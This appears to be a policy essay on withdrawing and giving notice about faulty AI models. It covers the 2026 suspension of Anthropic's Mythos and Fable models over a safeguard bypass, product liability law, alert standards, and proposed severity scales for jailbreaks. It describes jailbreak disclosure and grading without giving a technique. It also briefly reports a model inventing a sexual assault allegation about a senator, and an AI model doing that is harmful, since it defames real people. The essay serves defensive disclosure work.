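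More time would also have allowed a narrower order. The exemption of 26 June let approved organisations use Mythos with their foreign staff, and the government had already approved a list of organisations for the earlier model. If the first order had included such an exemption, many defenders could have kept working for those two weeks. Rozenshtein notes that broad controls that bar foreign employees from a model may also exclude some of the researchers needed to fix it.

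Waiting would have been risky because several companies knew of a bypass, and each extra day gave someone else a chance to find or leak it. Any flaws an attacker found in the meantime would have stayed useful after a later suspension. Anthropic could have reduced this risk, but not eliminated it, by searching Fable conversations for the technique, since it keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate such misuse. It could also have sent every security-related request to an older model during the check, leaving Fable available for other work.

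Nobody has measured the harm the suspension caused. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, who thought it shortened the time companies had to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. Foreign governments worried about relying on American models at all, and that worry may outlast the 18-day suspension. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned of countries that others could cut off overnight, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

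### Copies that nobody can recall

Fable's weights never left the servers that hosted it, so a shutdown could end all further use of it. But a hosted model's abilities can still be copied through distillation, in which someone sends the model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the replies. If a group had done this with Mythos before 12 June, the suspension would have stopped it from collecting more answers but not from using those it had. Withdrawing a model also doesn't stop people from exploiting software flaws they have already used it to find. At that point, telling the software's maker about the flaws does more good than withdrawing the model.

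Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that once downloadable weights are published, nobody can practically contain their worldwide distribution. Even a fast response may not help much. In April 2024, a Microsoft team published the weights of the language model WizardLM-2, then pulled them about a day later because it had skipped a required test for toxic output. Other people had already downloaded the files and reposted them. Microsoft acted sooner after release than the Commerce Department did with Fable, but achieved far less.

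Datasets spread in the same way, and withdrawing one does not remove the models already trained on it. In 2022 the German non-profit LAION released LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to images, with captions. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that more than 3,200 entries appeared to lead to images of child sexual abuse. Outside organisations confirmed more than 1,000 of them. LAION took the dataset offline, but people had been copying it for over a year and had used parts of it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.5.

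The late notice still helped. Because the dataset held links rather than images, child protection organisations could ask websites to delete the images, which made the links useless in every copy of the dataset. In August 2024 LAION published a cleaned version without 2,236 of the suspect links. Anyone with an old copy could compare the two versions and delete the links LAION had removed. A list of the bad links would have been simpler to use, but it would also have helped people who wanted the images find them.

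Deleting the links did nothing to the image generators, since a trained model doesn't need its training data to run. The company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its page on Hugging Face that same month, but other users kept the file available. The notice could still persuade developers to choose a different model for their next product.

A similar discovery in 2025 came after a longer delay. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection found about 680 suspected abuse images in NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images for training software to detect nudity. NudeNet had been online since 2019, and more than 250 academic works had used or cited it. The site that distributed it removed the images. Those citations offer a way to reach people who may hold copies, which a publisher usually doesn't have when downloads are anonymous.

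Developers can sometimes withdraw a downloadable model from the place where it does the most harm. In autumn 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Google's open-weight model Gemma had invented a sexual assault allegation against her. Google then removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where anyone could chat with it, but left the weights available for developers. People who downloaded Gemma could still make it invent allegations, but someone looking for quick facts about a politician was less likely to come across it.

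### What a withdrawal can still do

The Gemma case illustrates the best argument for withdrawing a model that has already spread. Many people who would misuse a model are curious, impulsive or lazy, and a small obstacle stops them. In the table's third row, withdrawal prevents 70% of the harm from casual users even though an equal substitute exists. How much that matters depends on the kind of danger. Casual users probably account for a large share of fake nude images, but they account for little of the danger from a model that can attack a bank, because such an attack takes persistence.

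A withdrawal can also give defenders time. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that one of the officials who wanted Mythos locked said the government might need only a few weeks to strengthen its systems. A few weeks can help if defenders patch important flaws before attackers get the same tool. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* likewise says there is limited time to strengthen defences before AI-assisted attacks become widespread.

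But the signatories of Stamos's letter wanted the models back for the same reason. Defenders use them to find the flaws, so a ban on everyone slows both sides, and may slow defenders more if attackers have substitutes. Restricting the public while giving defenders access would give defenders more time. From 26 June approved organisations could use Mythos 5 again while Fable 5 stayed offline for everyone, but this arrangement lasted only until 1 July. It also resembled Anthropic's release of Mythos in April, before there was a public version to withdraw.

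The last benefit is the effect on other companies. Kessler told the committee that developers now know the government has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to future models and to report serious bypasses quickly. If those promises lead someone to catch a truly dangerous flaw before release, the suspension could prove worthwhile even if it prevented no attacks in June.

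The precedent could also discourage useful behaviour. Stamos told Axios, in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), that the precedent suggested American models could not do defensive security research. An unnamed lawyer asked in Bloomberg Government why a developer would cooperate with government testing that might lead to drastic action. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that every model will have vulnerabilities that need patching, so a similar order could follow almost any release. Developers learned in June that the government could take a model offline within a day, but they still don't know how serious a bypass must be to prompt such an order.

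## Whether people should be told even when it is too late to act

Even when a developer is right to leave a flawed system running, it may be wrong to keep quiet about the flaw. Changing or removing the system affects only what it does from now on, whereas a notice can also help people who have already received bad advice but haven't yet come to harm. Most of the Canadian heart patients had little to gain from surgery, but a patient who knew about the advisory could still have the device checked more often.

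US law on medical devices treats notifying people and recalling a device as separate decisions. The U.S. Code's *Notification and other remedies* lets the government order a maker to notify people, to repair, replace or refund a device, or to recall it, and each order has its own conditions. If recalling a device from hospitals would endanger health more than leaving it there, the recall order can't include those hospitals, but it must still provide for notice to the patients at risk.

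### A chatbot that misread kidney tests

Suppose a hosted chatbot explains medical test results. From March to May, it told 4,000 users that a slightly abnormal kidney result was normal, when they should have repeated the test. An update in June happened to fix the error, which the developer discovers only in December. Of the 4,000 users, 200 had early kidney disease that treatment can slow. By December, 80 of them have learned of it from their doctors, and 120 still don't know.

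Removing the chatbot now would prevent none of this harm, because the current version reads the result correctly. Suppose removal would seriously harm five other people who rely on it. The developer could instead write to the 4,000. If half of them repeat the test, 60 learn that they are ill. If treatment spares a quarter of those 60 from serious harm, the letter prevents 15 cases. About 1,900 healthy users also take a test they didn't need. If one such test in 2,000 leads to a harmful procedure, the letter causes about one case.

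| Response in December | Serious harms prevented | Serious harms caused | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the chatbot without explanation | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Write to the 4,000 affected users | 15 | 1 | +14 |
| Warn all 200,000 people who asked about a kidney test | 15 | 50 | −35 |

The last row shows what might happen if the developer had deleted its records and couldn't tell who received the wrong answer.

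If the developer waits another year, perhaps only 40 of the 200 will still be undiagnosed. The letter would then prevent five serious harms and still cause about one, so it would be less useful but better than silence. Eventually treatment may come too late for everyone. The letter would then do slightly more physical harm than good, and sending it would need some other justification.

### Four reasons to tell people

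The most practical reason to tell people is that they can still do something about past harm. *Evaluating the implementation of a national disclosure policy for large-scale adverse events* describes how the US veterans' health system handles mistakes such as the incorrect cleaning of endoscopes, which can expose patients to HIV or hepatitis. It notes that the risk is often very low or uncertain, but the system requires hospitals to notify patients anyway, partly so that they can take any necessary action. People who used a faulty AI model can reread a contract it drafted or claim compensation. The best objection is that most people who receive such a notice have nothing wrong with them and will go through worry and needless tests. That objection is strong when the developer can't identify the people affected, as the table shows, and much weaker when it can.

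People may also have a right to know what they were exposed to, even if the knowledge changes nothing. *The views and experiences of patients and health‐care professionals on the disclosure*, a review of research on harm caused by medical care, starts from this right. It adds that disclosure maintains trust and that failing to disclose can lead to more lawsuits. A developer that keeps quiet decides for its users what matters to them, and it may be wrong. For instance, a user who learns of the kidney error might stop relying on the chatbot for a child's test results.

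Some people would rather not know about an error once it is too late to act. Someone with an untreatable illness may lose good months to worry, and nobody can take the information back. If an AI system gave wrong answers about kidney tests, its developer could respect both those who want to know and those who don't by telling users that some answers were wrong and letting each of them ask for details. The first message will still worry some people, but keeping the error secret would leave them no choice.

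A third reason to require late warnings is to deter future makers from delaying. If the law excuses a warning once it has become useless, a maker can escape the cost of warning people by waiting. Those who think a late notice would do more harm than good can object that it is wrong to frighten patients in order to discipline a company, and that a fine for the delay would be fairer. But a fine works only if someone discovers the delay. If a notice would cost the maker €5 million in claims and lost customers, and the chance of discovery is 10%, the fine has to exceed €50 million before waiting stops being profitable. A compulsory notice, however late, makes discovery far more likely.

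The penalty for a late notice should be smaller than the penalty for never giving one. Otherwise, a company that has already delayed has an incentive to keep hiding the fault. In some cases, a regulator could publicly disclose the delay after the danger has passed, which would preserve much of the deterrent without alarming patients who can no longer be helped.

Telling people can also help other makers avoid the same fault. If the chatbot misread kidney results because of an error in a widely used medical dataset, its competitors may have the same problem. A private technical report could warn them, but only those the developer knows about, and if the dataset is public, anyone may have built a product on it. A public technical report that leaves out users' details would reach more of these makers.

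### When silence is justified

The 1995 pill warning showed that the fear of panic has some basis. But the danger was real, and the lesson is to get advice to doctors before the news breaks, rather than hide it. Silence is justified only if there is specific evidence that people's reaction would do more harm than the notice prevents, and if no change in wording or channel would prevent that harm.

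Philips' recall of breathing machines shows how much the wording of a warning can matter. In June 2021 the company recalled certain ventilators and machines for sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, because foam inside them could break down. It initially advised some users to stop therapy before consulting a doctor. In November Philips (2021) instead advised them to consult a doctor about a suitable treatment plan. The danger was the same, but users could now get medical help in weighing the risk from the foam against the risk of going untreated.

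Too little notice was a problem in the same recall. On 10 March 2022, nine months after the recall began, the FDA ordered Philips to notify all device users. The FDA thought a significant portion of patients were probably still unaware of the risk and, according to MedTech Dive, called the company's efforts "inadequate". A later court settlement dealt with repairs, replacements and refunds. According to the FDA, the settlement also required Philips to try several times to contact patients about how to receive one.

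If attackers don't already know about a flaw, the risk of informing them can justify an embargo while the maker prepares a repair. If nobody can repair the flaw, as with some downloaded models, the maker can still warn the people best placed to defend against an attack, without publishing the method.

Some warnings are useless to everyone who receives them. A company that withholds a warning for this reason should be able to show that the danger has ended and that recipients would have no treatment to seek, no past output to correct, no claim to make and no future decision that the news might change. Few serious faults meet all of these conditions, but trivial ones often do, and users who are notified of every trivial fault may start to ignore later notices.

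A maker has an interest in predicting panic, so someone else should check its prediction. Under the U.S. Code, a notification order must include the patients at risk unless the government determines that telling them would endanger their health more than not telling them. Even then, their doctors have to inform them. The exception changes who tells patients and how, and it leaves the decision with the government, which doesn't lose customers by disclosing the fault.

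### The duty to warn after sale in the United States

US courts also distinguish warning from recall. They often rely on the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law of civil wrongs. It isn't binding, but many states have adopted parts of it. The volume on product liability dates from 1998. Under its section 10, a seller is liable for harm caused by its failure to warn after the sale if a reasonable person in its position would have given a warning. Four conditions have to hold:

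- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
- It can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they don't know about the risk.
- It can communicate the warning effectively, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

In *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire applied these conditions to a golf car made by Textron. Roderick Jenks fell from the back of the car in July 2006 and was seriously injured. Three years earlier, a lawyer for the family of someone who had died in a similar fall had written to ask Textron to put a warning on the back of its cars. Textron's assistant general counsel asked for more details but apparently didn't pass the letter on within the company. The court predicted that New Hampshire's supreme court would recognise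 the duty to warn after sale and allowed evidence on this at trial, but it did not decide whether Textron was liable.

Section 10 gives the kidney patients a strong argument for the letter, because the developer can identify them and they can still take the test. It gives little support to a right to know for its own sake, because it covers only harm that a warning could have prevented. Once treatment is useless, failing to send a letter may no longer cause any harm that a court could compensate under the section.

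Henderson and Twerski, who drafted the Restatement's volume on product liability, criticized the duty to warn customers after a sale, calling it "timeless" and a "monster duty", according to Ross (2003), in *Analyzing Manufacturers' Duties with Respect to Post-Sale Safety Improvements*. A maker of long-lived machines might have to trace owners decades after the sale. The developer of a hosted chatbot has a lighter burden because it can show users a message the next time they log in, though it can't reach those who never return this way.

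Section 11 is much narrower. A seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if either the government has specifically required a recall or the seller has begun one voluntarily, and the seller then fails to carry it out reasonably. Bexis (2024), writing on a defence-side blog, lists decisions from dozens of states that refuse to impose a wider duty. The Restatement's reasons are that makers would face incalculable costs if every safety improvement obliged them to recall older products, and that government agencies are better able than courts to gather data on a recall's likely effects.

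A 1993 California case shows the difference between a duty to warn after sale and a duty to recall. The FDA had decided that warnings were adequate for an over-the-counter medicine while researchers studied a suspected danger, and the court refused to hold the maker liable for not withdrawing it. Bexis reports that Illinois, by contrast, rejects both duties.

These rules give makers mixed incentives. A maker can be liable for botching a voluntary recall even if it might not have been liable for never starting one. Medmarc's *Post-Sale Duties* also explains that a maker remains liable for selling a defective product even if it later warns people. This gives makers less reason to use warnings as a cheap substitute for safety, but it also reduces what they gain by admitting a fault.

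### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, lets injured people claim compensation for defective products without proving that the maker was careless. It covers software, including AI systems and hosted services, and treats AI developers as manufacturers. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside commercial activity.

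The new rules apply to products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write them into national law. A 1985 directive still covers earlier products. Read literally, neither rule covers a product launched on 9 December. Austria's draft law avoids this gap by covering products launched after 8 December, but its parliament still had no government bill by 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Germany had published its law in October. An older chatbot may come under the new rules after a large enough update, because the Directive treats a substantially modified product as new.

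A manufacturer's liability used to depend mainly on the state of a product when it was released. Under the Directive, a product stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. During that time, it can't escape liability by showing that a faulty update introduced the defect after launch, or that the product became unsafe because it lacked a necessary safety update. It can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. But the Directive's preamble applies that test to the whole period of control, so a manufacturer may still be liable for a defect that was undiscoverable at launch if it could have found it a year later.

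This reduces the incentive not to look for defects, but the Directive doesn't require manufacturers to provide updates, and none of its articles requires them to tell users about a defect. Instead, its preamble asks member states to make sure that consumer authorities give affected people the information they need to make a claim.

The time limits on claims affect a manufacturer's incentive to stay silent. An injured person has three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. A prompt notice starts this three-year period and can free the manufacturer from most claims within a few years. But the right to compensation usually ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A manufacturer that stays silent long enough may never have to pay people who didn't know they had a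 claim.

Admitting a fault carries less legal risk than a manufacturer might fear. Releasing an update doesn't in itself show that the previous version was defective. A court can take a recall into account, but the recall alone doesn't create a presumption that the product was defective.

The kidney patients could claim for personal injury if the developer had launched the chatbot under the new rules. The developer might reply that the wrong answer was information, which the Directive doesn't count as a product. The patients could respond that the AI system itself malfunctioned, and the Directive expressly covers AI systems. Courts will have to decide whether to treat wrong advice from a chatbot as information or as a malfunction of the system.

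A legal chatbot's users may have no such claim. Suppose it gave 500 tenants the wrong deadline for reclaiming a deposit, and all of them missed the real one. The Directive excludes purely financial losses like theirs, a limit that ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) also points out for AI agents. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that EU lawmakers are divided over whether to bring back separate liability rules for AI. Removing the chatbot wouldn't recover the deposits. A letter about the error would let the tenants ask their landlords or a court to accept a late claim, or seek compensation from the developer under national contract law.

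## Designing alerts that still help when they arrive late

A letter telling the 500 tenants that the legal chatbot gave out the wrong deadline would also need to say when this happened, whether a late claim is still possible, and where to send one.

An early alert can often just name the danger and tell people to stop using the product. After a long delay, some recipients have already stopped, others have come to depend on the product, and the danger may have ended or spread. Emergency services, software makers and medical regulators have found ways to deal with these differences, and AI developers could borrow most of their methods.

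### Dates for the danger as well as the notice

An agency that warns the public about a flood or a fire can write one message in a standard format and send it through sirens, phones, television and road signs. *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010), published by the technical standards body OASIS, defines this format, known as CAP. CAP records the timing of the danger separately from the timing of the message. The table applies CAP's main time fields to the letter about misread kidney tests, with invented dates.

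| CAP field | Meaning | Kidney letter |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | When the event begins | 1 March |
| Sent | When the sender issues the message | 7 December |
| Effective | When the information takes effect | 7 December |
| Expires | When the information lapses | 7 March |
| Urgency | How soon people should act | Future |

The expiry time is easy to misread because it applies to the information in the message rather than to the event. A flood warning can expire at six o'clock while the water is still rising, because the forecaster plans to issue a new one by then. In 2015 the OASIS committee responsible for CAP planned an extra parameter, eventEnd, for the time when the event itself ends. In the kidney letter, eventEnd would show that the chatbot had read the results correctly since June, so people who used it in autumn needn't worry.

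CAP's urgency scale has five values: Immediate, Expected (within the next hour), Future (in the near future), Past and Unknown. Past means that people no longer need to act, but they may still need to act after an event is over. The chatbot's error ended in June, but 120 people with kidney disease still don't know they have it, so Future fits the letter better than Past. A developer that marked every repaired fault as Past would be telling those people that they don't need to act.

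The sender can also choose a recommended response from a short list that includes Evacuate, Shelter, Monitor, None and AllClear. AllClear means that the event no longer poses a threat, but the alert can still include follow-up instructions. This would suit a case where the developer has repaired a coding model but its faulty code remains in customers' programs. No response on the list quite covers repeating a blood test, because CAP was built for emergencies such as fires and storms. But the field is optional, and the sender can explain what to do in ordinary words.

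AI incident reports could record dates in a similar way. Sidhu and colleagues propose a template with a start date, a detection date and an end date. The reporter marks each as known, estimated or unknown, so a company can report early without inventing a precise date. The template defines the end as the day the system returned to normal, which avoids the ambiguity in the European Commission's form. For the kidney error that day falls in June, so whoever writes a public alert based on the report would also have to state whether anyone still needs to act.

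### Severity ratings that change with time

A danger can become more or less serious while a warning is on its way. Software administrators, who may face hundreds of new flaws a month, need to know how serious each one is now. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), developed at Carnegie Mellon University, gives them a decision tree instead of a single score. In the version used by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, an analyst answers four questions:

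- Has anyone used the flaw in an attack, or published working attack code?
- Can attackers automate the attack?
- Would a successful attacker gain partial or total control?
- How much would an attack affect essential services and public well-being?

The answers lead to one of four decisions. Track means patching on the usual schedule, and Track* means doing so while watching closely for changes. Attend means patching sooner than usual, and Act means patching as soon as possible, with the organisation's leaders involved.

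Suppose attackers could automate an attack and gain total control, with a medium effect on services. If nobody has attacked or published working attack code, the decision is Track. It becomes Track* when someone publishes working code, and Act when attacks begin. An administrator who reads the notice three months late needs to know whether the situation has changed, so a late alert should state whether attacks are happening and the date someone last checked.

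SSVC would have done little to speed up the PHP2Shell fix. Nobody had a working attack in 2024, and the one that Calif reported in August 2026 was private, so the answer to the first question would have stayed at its lowest value until days before the patch. The tree uses current evidence of attacks and does not forecast them. It also has no question about what a patch might break, so an administrator has to consider that separately.

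The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10. AI developers had no comparable way to rate a jailbreak when the US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026. When the government lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic proposed a scale that it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that the proposal is explicitly modelled on CVSS.

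Anthropic followed with an early draft of the scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level depends on the sum of four scores:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is how many different offensive tasks the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores zero.
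- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps secret gets zero.

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the sum sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise, for instance if the developer has no quick fix.

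Delay can lower a jailbreak's score for capability gain but raise its score for discoverability. Anthropic illustrates the fall with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak scores zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw. But discoverability rises if a secret technique leaks, so a jailbreak can also become more dangerous while the developer is deciding what to do. Ratings should therefore be dated, and anyone planning to act on an old rating should repeat it first.

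The scale would not have settled the dispute over Fable, but it would have shown both sides that they disagreed about capability gain. Anthropic's test results imply a gain of about zero, while officials who thought the bypass opened up Mythos's full hacking ability would have scored it near the top.

It is also difficult to decide who should score severity. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers listen to outside researchers but dispute how severe their findings are, and decide alone how long a fix may take. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of these developers. The think tank CNAS (2026) wants the US government to collect jailbreak reports centrally, assess their severity and base its response on that assessment. That would remove the developer's conflict of interest, but in June outsiders could not check the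 government's own assessment.

The idea has since spread beyond Anthropic and its partners. In November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed a CVSS-style system for grading jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and how easy they are to deploy. These criteria correspond closely to three of Anthropic's four measures.

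All these scales rate the danger but not the harm a response would do. A CJS-4 rating is a good reason to act quickly, but the quickest useful action may be to add a filter. A developer that automatically withdrew the model at the top rating would ignore everyone who depends on it.

### Which products and versions are affected

When a component turns out to be faulty, customers of every product that contains it want to know whether theirs is affected. Some will stop using a safe product if nobody tells them. Software makers can answer with a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) notice, a file that other programs can read. It gives each product one of four statuses:

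- Not affected, with a reason. The product might include the faulty component but never run the faulty part.
- Affected, with advice on what to do.
- Fixed.
- Under investigation.

A customer's software can compare these notices with a list of the customer's installed products and show only those that need attention. The last status is useful for a late alert because customers learn from it that the maker knows about the problem and hasn't yet ruled out that their product is affected.

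AI developers would have to be more exact about versions. A developer can change a hosted model without changing its name, so a status has to give the dates during which the faulty version was in use. The start-up with the mental health assistant could then check whether its patients had used that version. Downloadable models are harder to track, since people modify them and pass them on under new names, and the original developer may not know whether the modified versions still have the fault.

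A report also has to give the developer enough detail to identify the version with the fault. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The forms had between seven and 53 fields. Most systems recorded only the model's name or left the details to an open text box, although developers said they needed the version, the product through which the person used it, and the person's location.

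FLARE-AI is an open-source form designed to fix this. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it on purpose, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The other two answers determine which further questions appear. Only six fields are required, but a reporter can fill in up to 30.

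The form then produces a machine-readable report that the reporter can download or send to several developers, security agencies and incident databases at once. This could reduce reporting delays for a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, since the researcher would otherwise have to find and fill in each company's form. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass such reports on to their competitors.

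They also found that only two of the existing forms, from Google and the CERT Coordination Center, recorded whether the reporter had already published the flaw or was about to. A developer needs that information to choose between an embargo and an immediate warning.

Nobody has yet shown that FLARE-AI speeds up repairs. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had found before, and the team fixed the parts that confused them. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to measure how the system affects the number of reports and how quickly they are handled. They also warn that collecting flaw reports in one place could attract attackers, so the system doesn't store them by default. Easier reporting will also bring in more weak reports, and a developer that can't sort reports quickly may take longer to notice the serious ones.

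### A provisional notice or a confirmed one

A developer with an unconfirmed report can warn people now or wait until it is sure. The US Food and Drug Administration has moved towards warning sooner. It used to publicise many medical device recalls only after classifying their risk. In November 2024 it began issuing early alerts for some types of device when it learned of a company action it considered likely to be a high-risk recall. It extended the alerts to all medical devices in September 2025 and updates them as it learns more.

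The days gained are easy to count, but they help patients only if hospitals use them. A fair test of the programme would compare how soon hospitals checked or set aside affected devices before and after it began, and how often they did so for devices that turned out to be safe.

Whether a developer should send a provisional notice depends on how long confirmation would take. Suppose a fault, if real, harms two people a day, and confirming it takes ten days. A provisional notice would prevent 30% of the harm in that time, or six cases, but would cause one case through misunderstanding whether or not the fault is real. The notice is worth sending if the fault is more than 17% likely to be real. If confirmation takes only one day, the notice could prevent at most 0.6 of a case, fewer than the one it would cause, so the developer should wait.

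A false alarm may also make people slower to respond next time. If that delay does as much harm as two more cases, the threshold in the ten-day example rises from 17% to 38%. Developers can lower it again by asking people to do less. Asking them to double-check certain answers does little harm if the fault turns out not to exist, but telling them to stop using the product, as Philips' first notice about its breathing machines did, can do a lot.

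CAP lets the sender mark how certain the danger is. Observed means that the event has happened or is happening, Likely means that its chance is above about 50%, and Possible means that its chance is lower. The sender can later replace the message with an update or cancel it. In one scenario in the standard, officials discover they have sent a false warning and cancel it. The cancellation stops the telephone systems that are still dialling and returns road signs to normal.

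An AI developer can do the same with a banner inside its product, but it can't recall an email. It should therefore link every email to a page that shows the current status, and send corrections to the same people. Sidhu and colleagues suggest linking reports to authorities in a similar way, by giving the initial, follow-up and final reports the same identifying number.

Anthropic has said that for the most dangerous jailbreaks, it would begin temporary countermeasures as soon as it confirms their severity, and would staff the main reporting channels day and night. Waiting for confirmation is reasonable if it takes hours, but if it took a week, Anthropic could send a provisional notice to the companies that build on the model before confirming the severity.

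### Whether people act on alerts

Weather forecasters have studied false alarms for longer than anyone in AI, and their results conflict. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes in parts of the United States with different shares of false warnings. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found that the local share of false alarms didn't predict whether people took shelter.

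The first study used data on actual casualties, but places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier. The second relied on what people said they did. Together they justify some caution about false alarms, but they don't justify withholding a warning about a danger that is probably real.

Stating the odds in an alert may work better than trying to avoid every false alarm. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes an experiment in which volunteers decided whether to treat a town's roads against ice. Slightly reducing false alarms made no clear difference to their decisions. When the forecast also gave the probability of freezing, they followed the advice more often and made better decisions. This may not carry over to AI alerts, because the volunteers played a repeated game with immediate feedback, while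 most AI users will rarely see a serious alert.

The best evidence that a late notice can help comes from Heartbleed, a flaw in software that encrypts web traffic. Three weeks after it became public in April 2014, Durumeric, Li and colleagues scanned the internet for servers that were still vulnerable and emailed half of the operators. They report in *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014) that 39.5% of that group then patched, compared with 26.8% of the group they had not yet contacted. The flaw had been in the news for weeks, so the emails seem to have reached people who had missed it or hadn't realised it affected them.

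*You've Got Vulnerability* (Li, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016) reports a follow-up experiment that tested different messages notifying thousands of organisations about other security problems. Messages worked best when they went directly to the people responsible and included the details. Even then, most recipients did nothing and a second message didn't help, so a developer shouldn't assume that its customers are safe once it has emailed them.

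Too many alerts can also overwhelm the staff who monitor an AI system. Sidhu and colleagues recommend combining duplicates and showing the most serious alerts first, but they say an automatic rule should never hide a severe alert or a new type of problem. Customers need this protection too, so a company shouldn't announce a spelling error in the same format as a dangerous fault.

### An alert about an AI model, rewritten

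Suppose that home-care agencies use a hosted model called Tern 4 to write a daily plan for each patient, including which medicines a carer should give. Since an update three months ago, it has sometimes left out evening medicines. The developer sends this alert:

> URGENT PATIENT SAFETY ISSUE: Some Tern outputs may be inaccurate. Please stop using Tern immediately until further notice. We apologise for any inconvenience.

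An agency that obeys it will have no plans for tomorrow, and one that ignores it won't know which plans to check. A better version would be longer:

> Tern 4 can leave evening medicines off care plans. Check today's plan for every patient who takes nine or more medicines. This notice is provisional and was issued at 10:00 UTC on 4 December. The fault began on 2 September and continues. We have found missing medicines in 14 of 3,000 daily plans, all for patients who take nine or more. We don't yet know whether anyone has come to harm. If you use Tern 4 now, keep it running until you have another way to plan visits, and compare each plan with the patient's prescription before a carer uses it. If a patient has missed a medicine, ask a pharmacist or doctor before giving an extra dose. If you are about to start using Tern 4, wait for our all-clear. If you stopped using it after 2 September, check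 any plan it wrote that your carers still follow. You can switch to Tern 3 in the settings. Yesterday we ran it on 2,000 test plans, including the 14 faulty ones, and it left out no medicines. It doesn't plan travel between patients, so you will need to do that yourself. Certain wording in a patient's notes triggers the fault. We won't publish it before 18 December, when we expect to finish the repair, because someone could use it deliberately. If we see that happening, we will tell you sooner. We will update this notice by 11 December, even if nothing has changed, and send an all-clear when the repaired model passes the same 2,000 tests. Our safety line is open day and night.

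The new first sentence states the fault, and the second tells people what to do. Together they fit within the 160 characters that CAP suggests for a headline, because some phones show only the headline. The new version omits "urgent" because "today" is more precise.

An agency can use the start date to decide how far back to look, and the word "continues" shows that today's plans need checking too. The alert gives a figure of 14 in 3,000 instead of "some outputs", so an agency with 400 patients can work out that it should expect about two faulty plans a day.

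That figure is also why the alert no longer tells everyone to stop. If the agency switched Tern off overnight and more than two patients missed their medicine in the confusion, it would do more harm that day than if it had ignored the alert. Checking the plans avoids most of the harm from either choice. New customers don't depend on Tern yet, so waiting does them little harm. Former customers need a warning about their old plans, which the original alert didn't include.

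The alert includes advice about extra doses because a frightened carer may try to make up for a missed medicine, which can be dangerous with some drugs. An alert about a companion chatbot might instead advise people to reduce their use gradually. As the 1995 pill warning showed, such advice can fail if people hear the news first, so any press statement should also include the sentence about keeping Tern running.

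The developer tested the fallback before recommending it and says what it can't do. Without the warning about travel, an agency might switch to Tern 3 and find out the next morning that nobody had planned the routes.

In the paragraph about the hidden wording, the developer tells customers that it is holding something back, why, and until when. The developer could send the wording privately to the larger agencies' security teams so that they can search patients' notes for it. CAP supports this with a Restricted setting for messages to people who need them for their work.

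The review date protects customers from an alert that nobody remembers to withdraw, as happened for years with varenicline. Stating in advance which tests the repaired model must pass also makes it harder for the developer to declare the danger over just because customers are complaining. The all-clear should go to everyone who received the alert, including agencies that have left, and should repeat the advice about old plans.

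The alert no longer includes an apology. The developer can send the apology separately, with information about compensation, after customers have finished checking their plans.

### Which rules have been tested

Most of these rules are sensible inferences, and few have been tested in experiments. None of the experiments below involved an AI model.

| Rule | Support |
|---|---|
| Contact affected people directly, even if the news is old | Field experiment by Durumeric and colleagues |
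| Put the details in the message itself | Field experiment by Li and colleagues, with modest effects |
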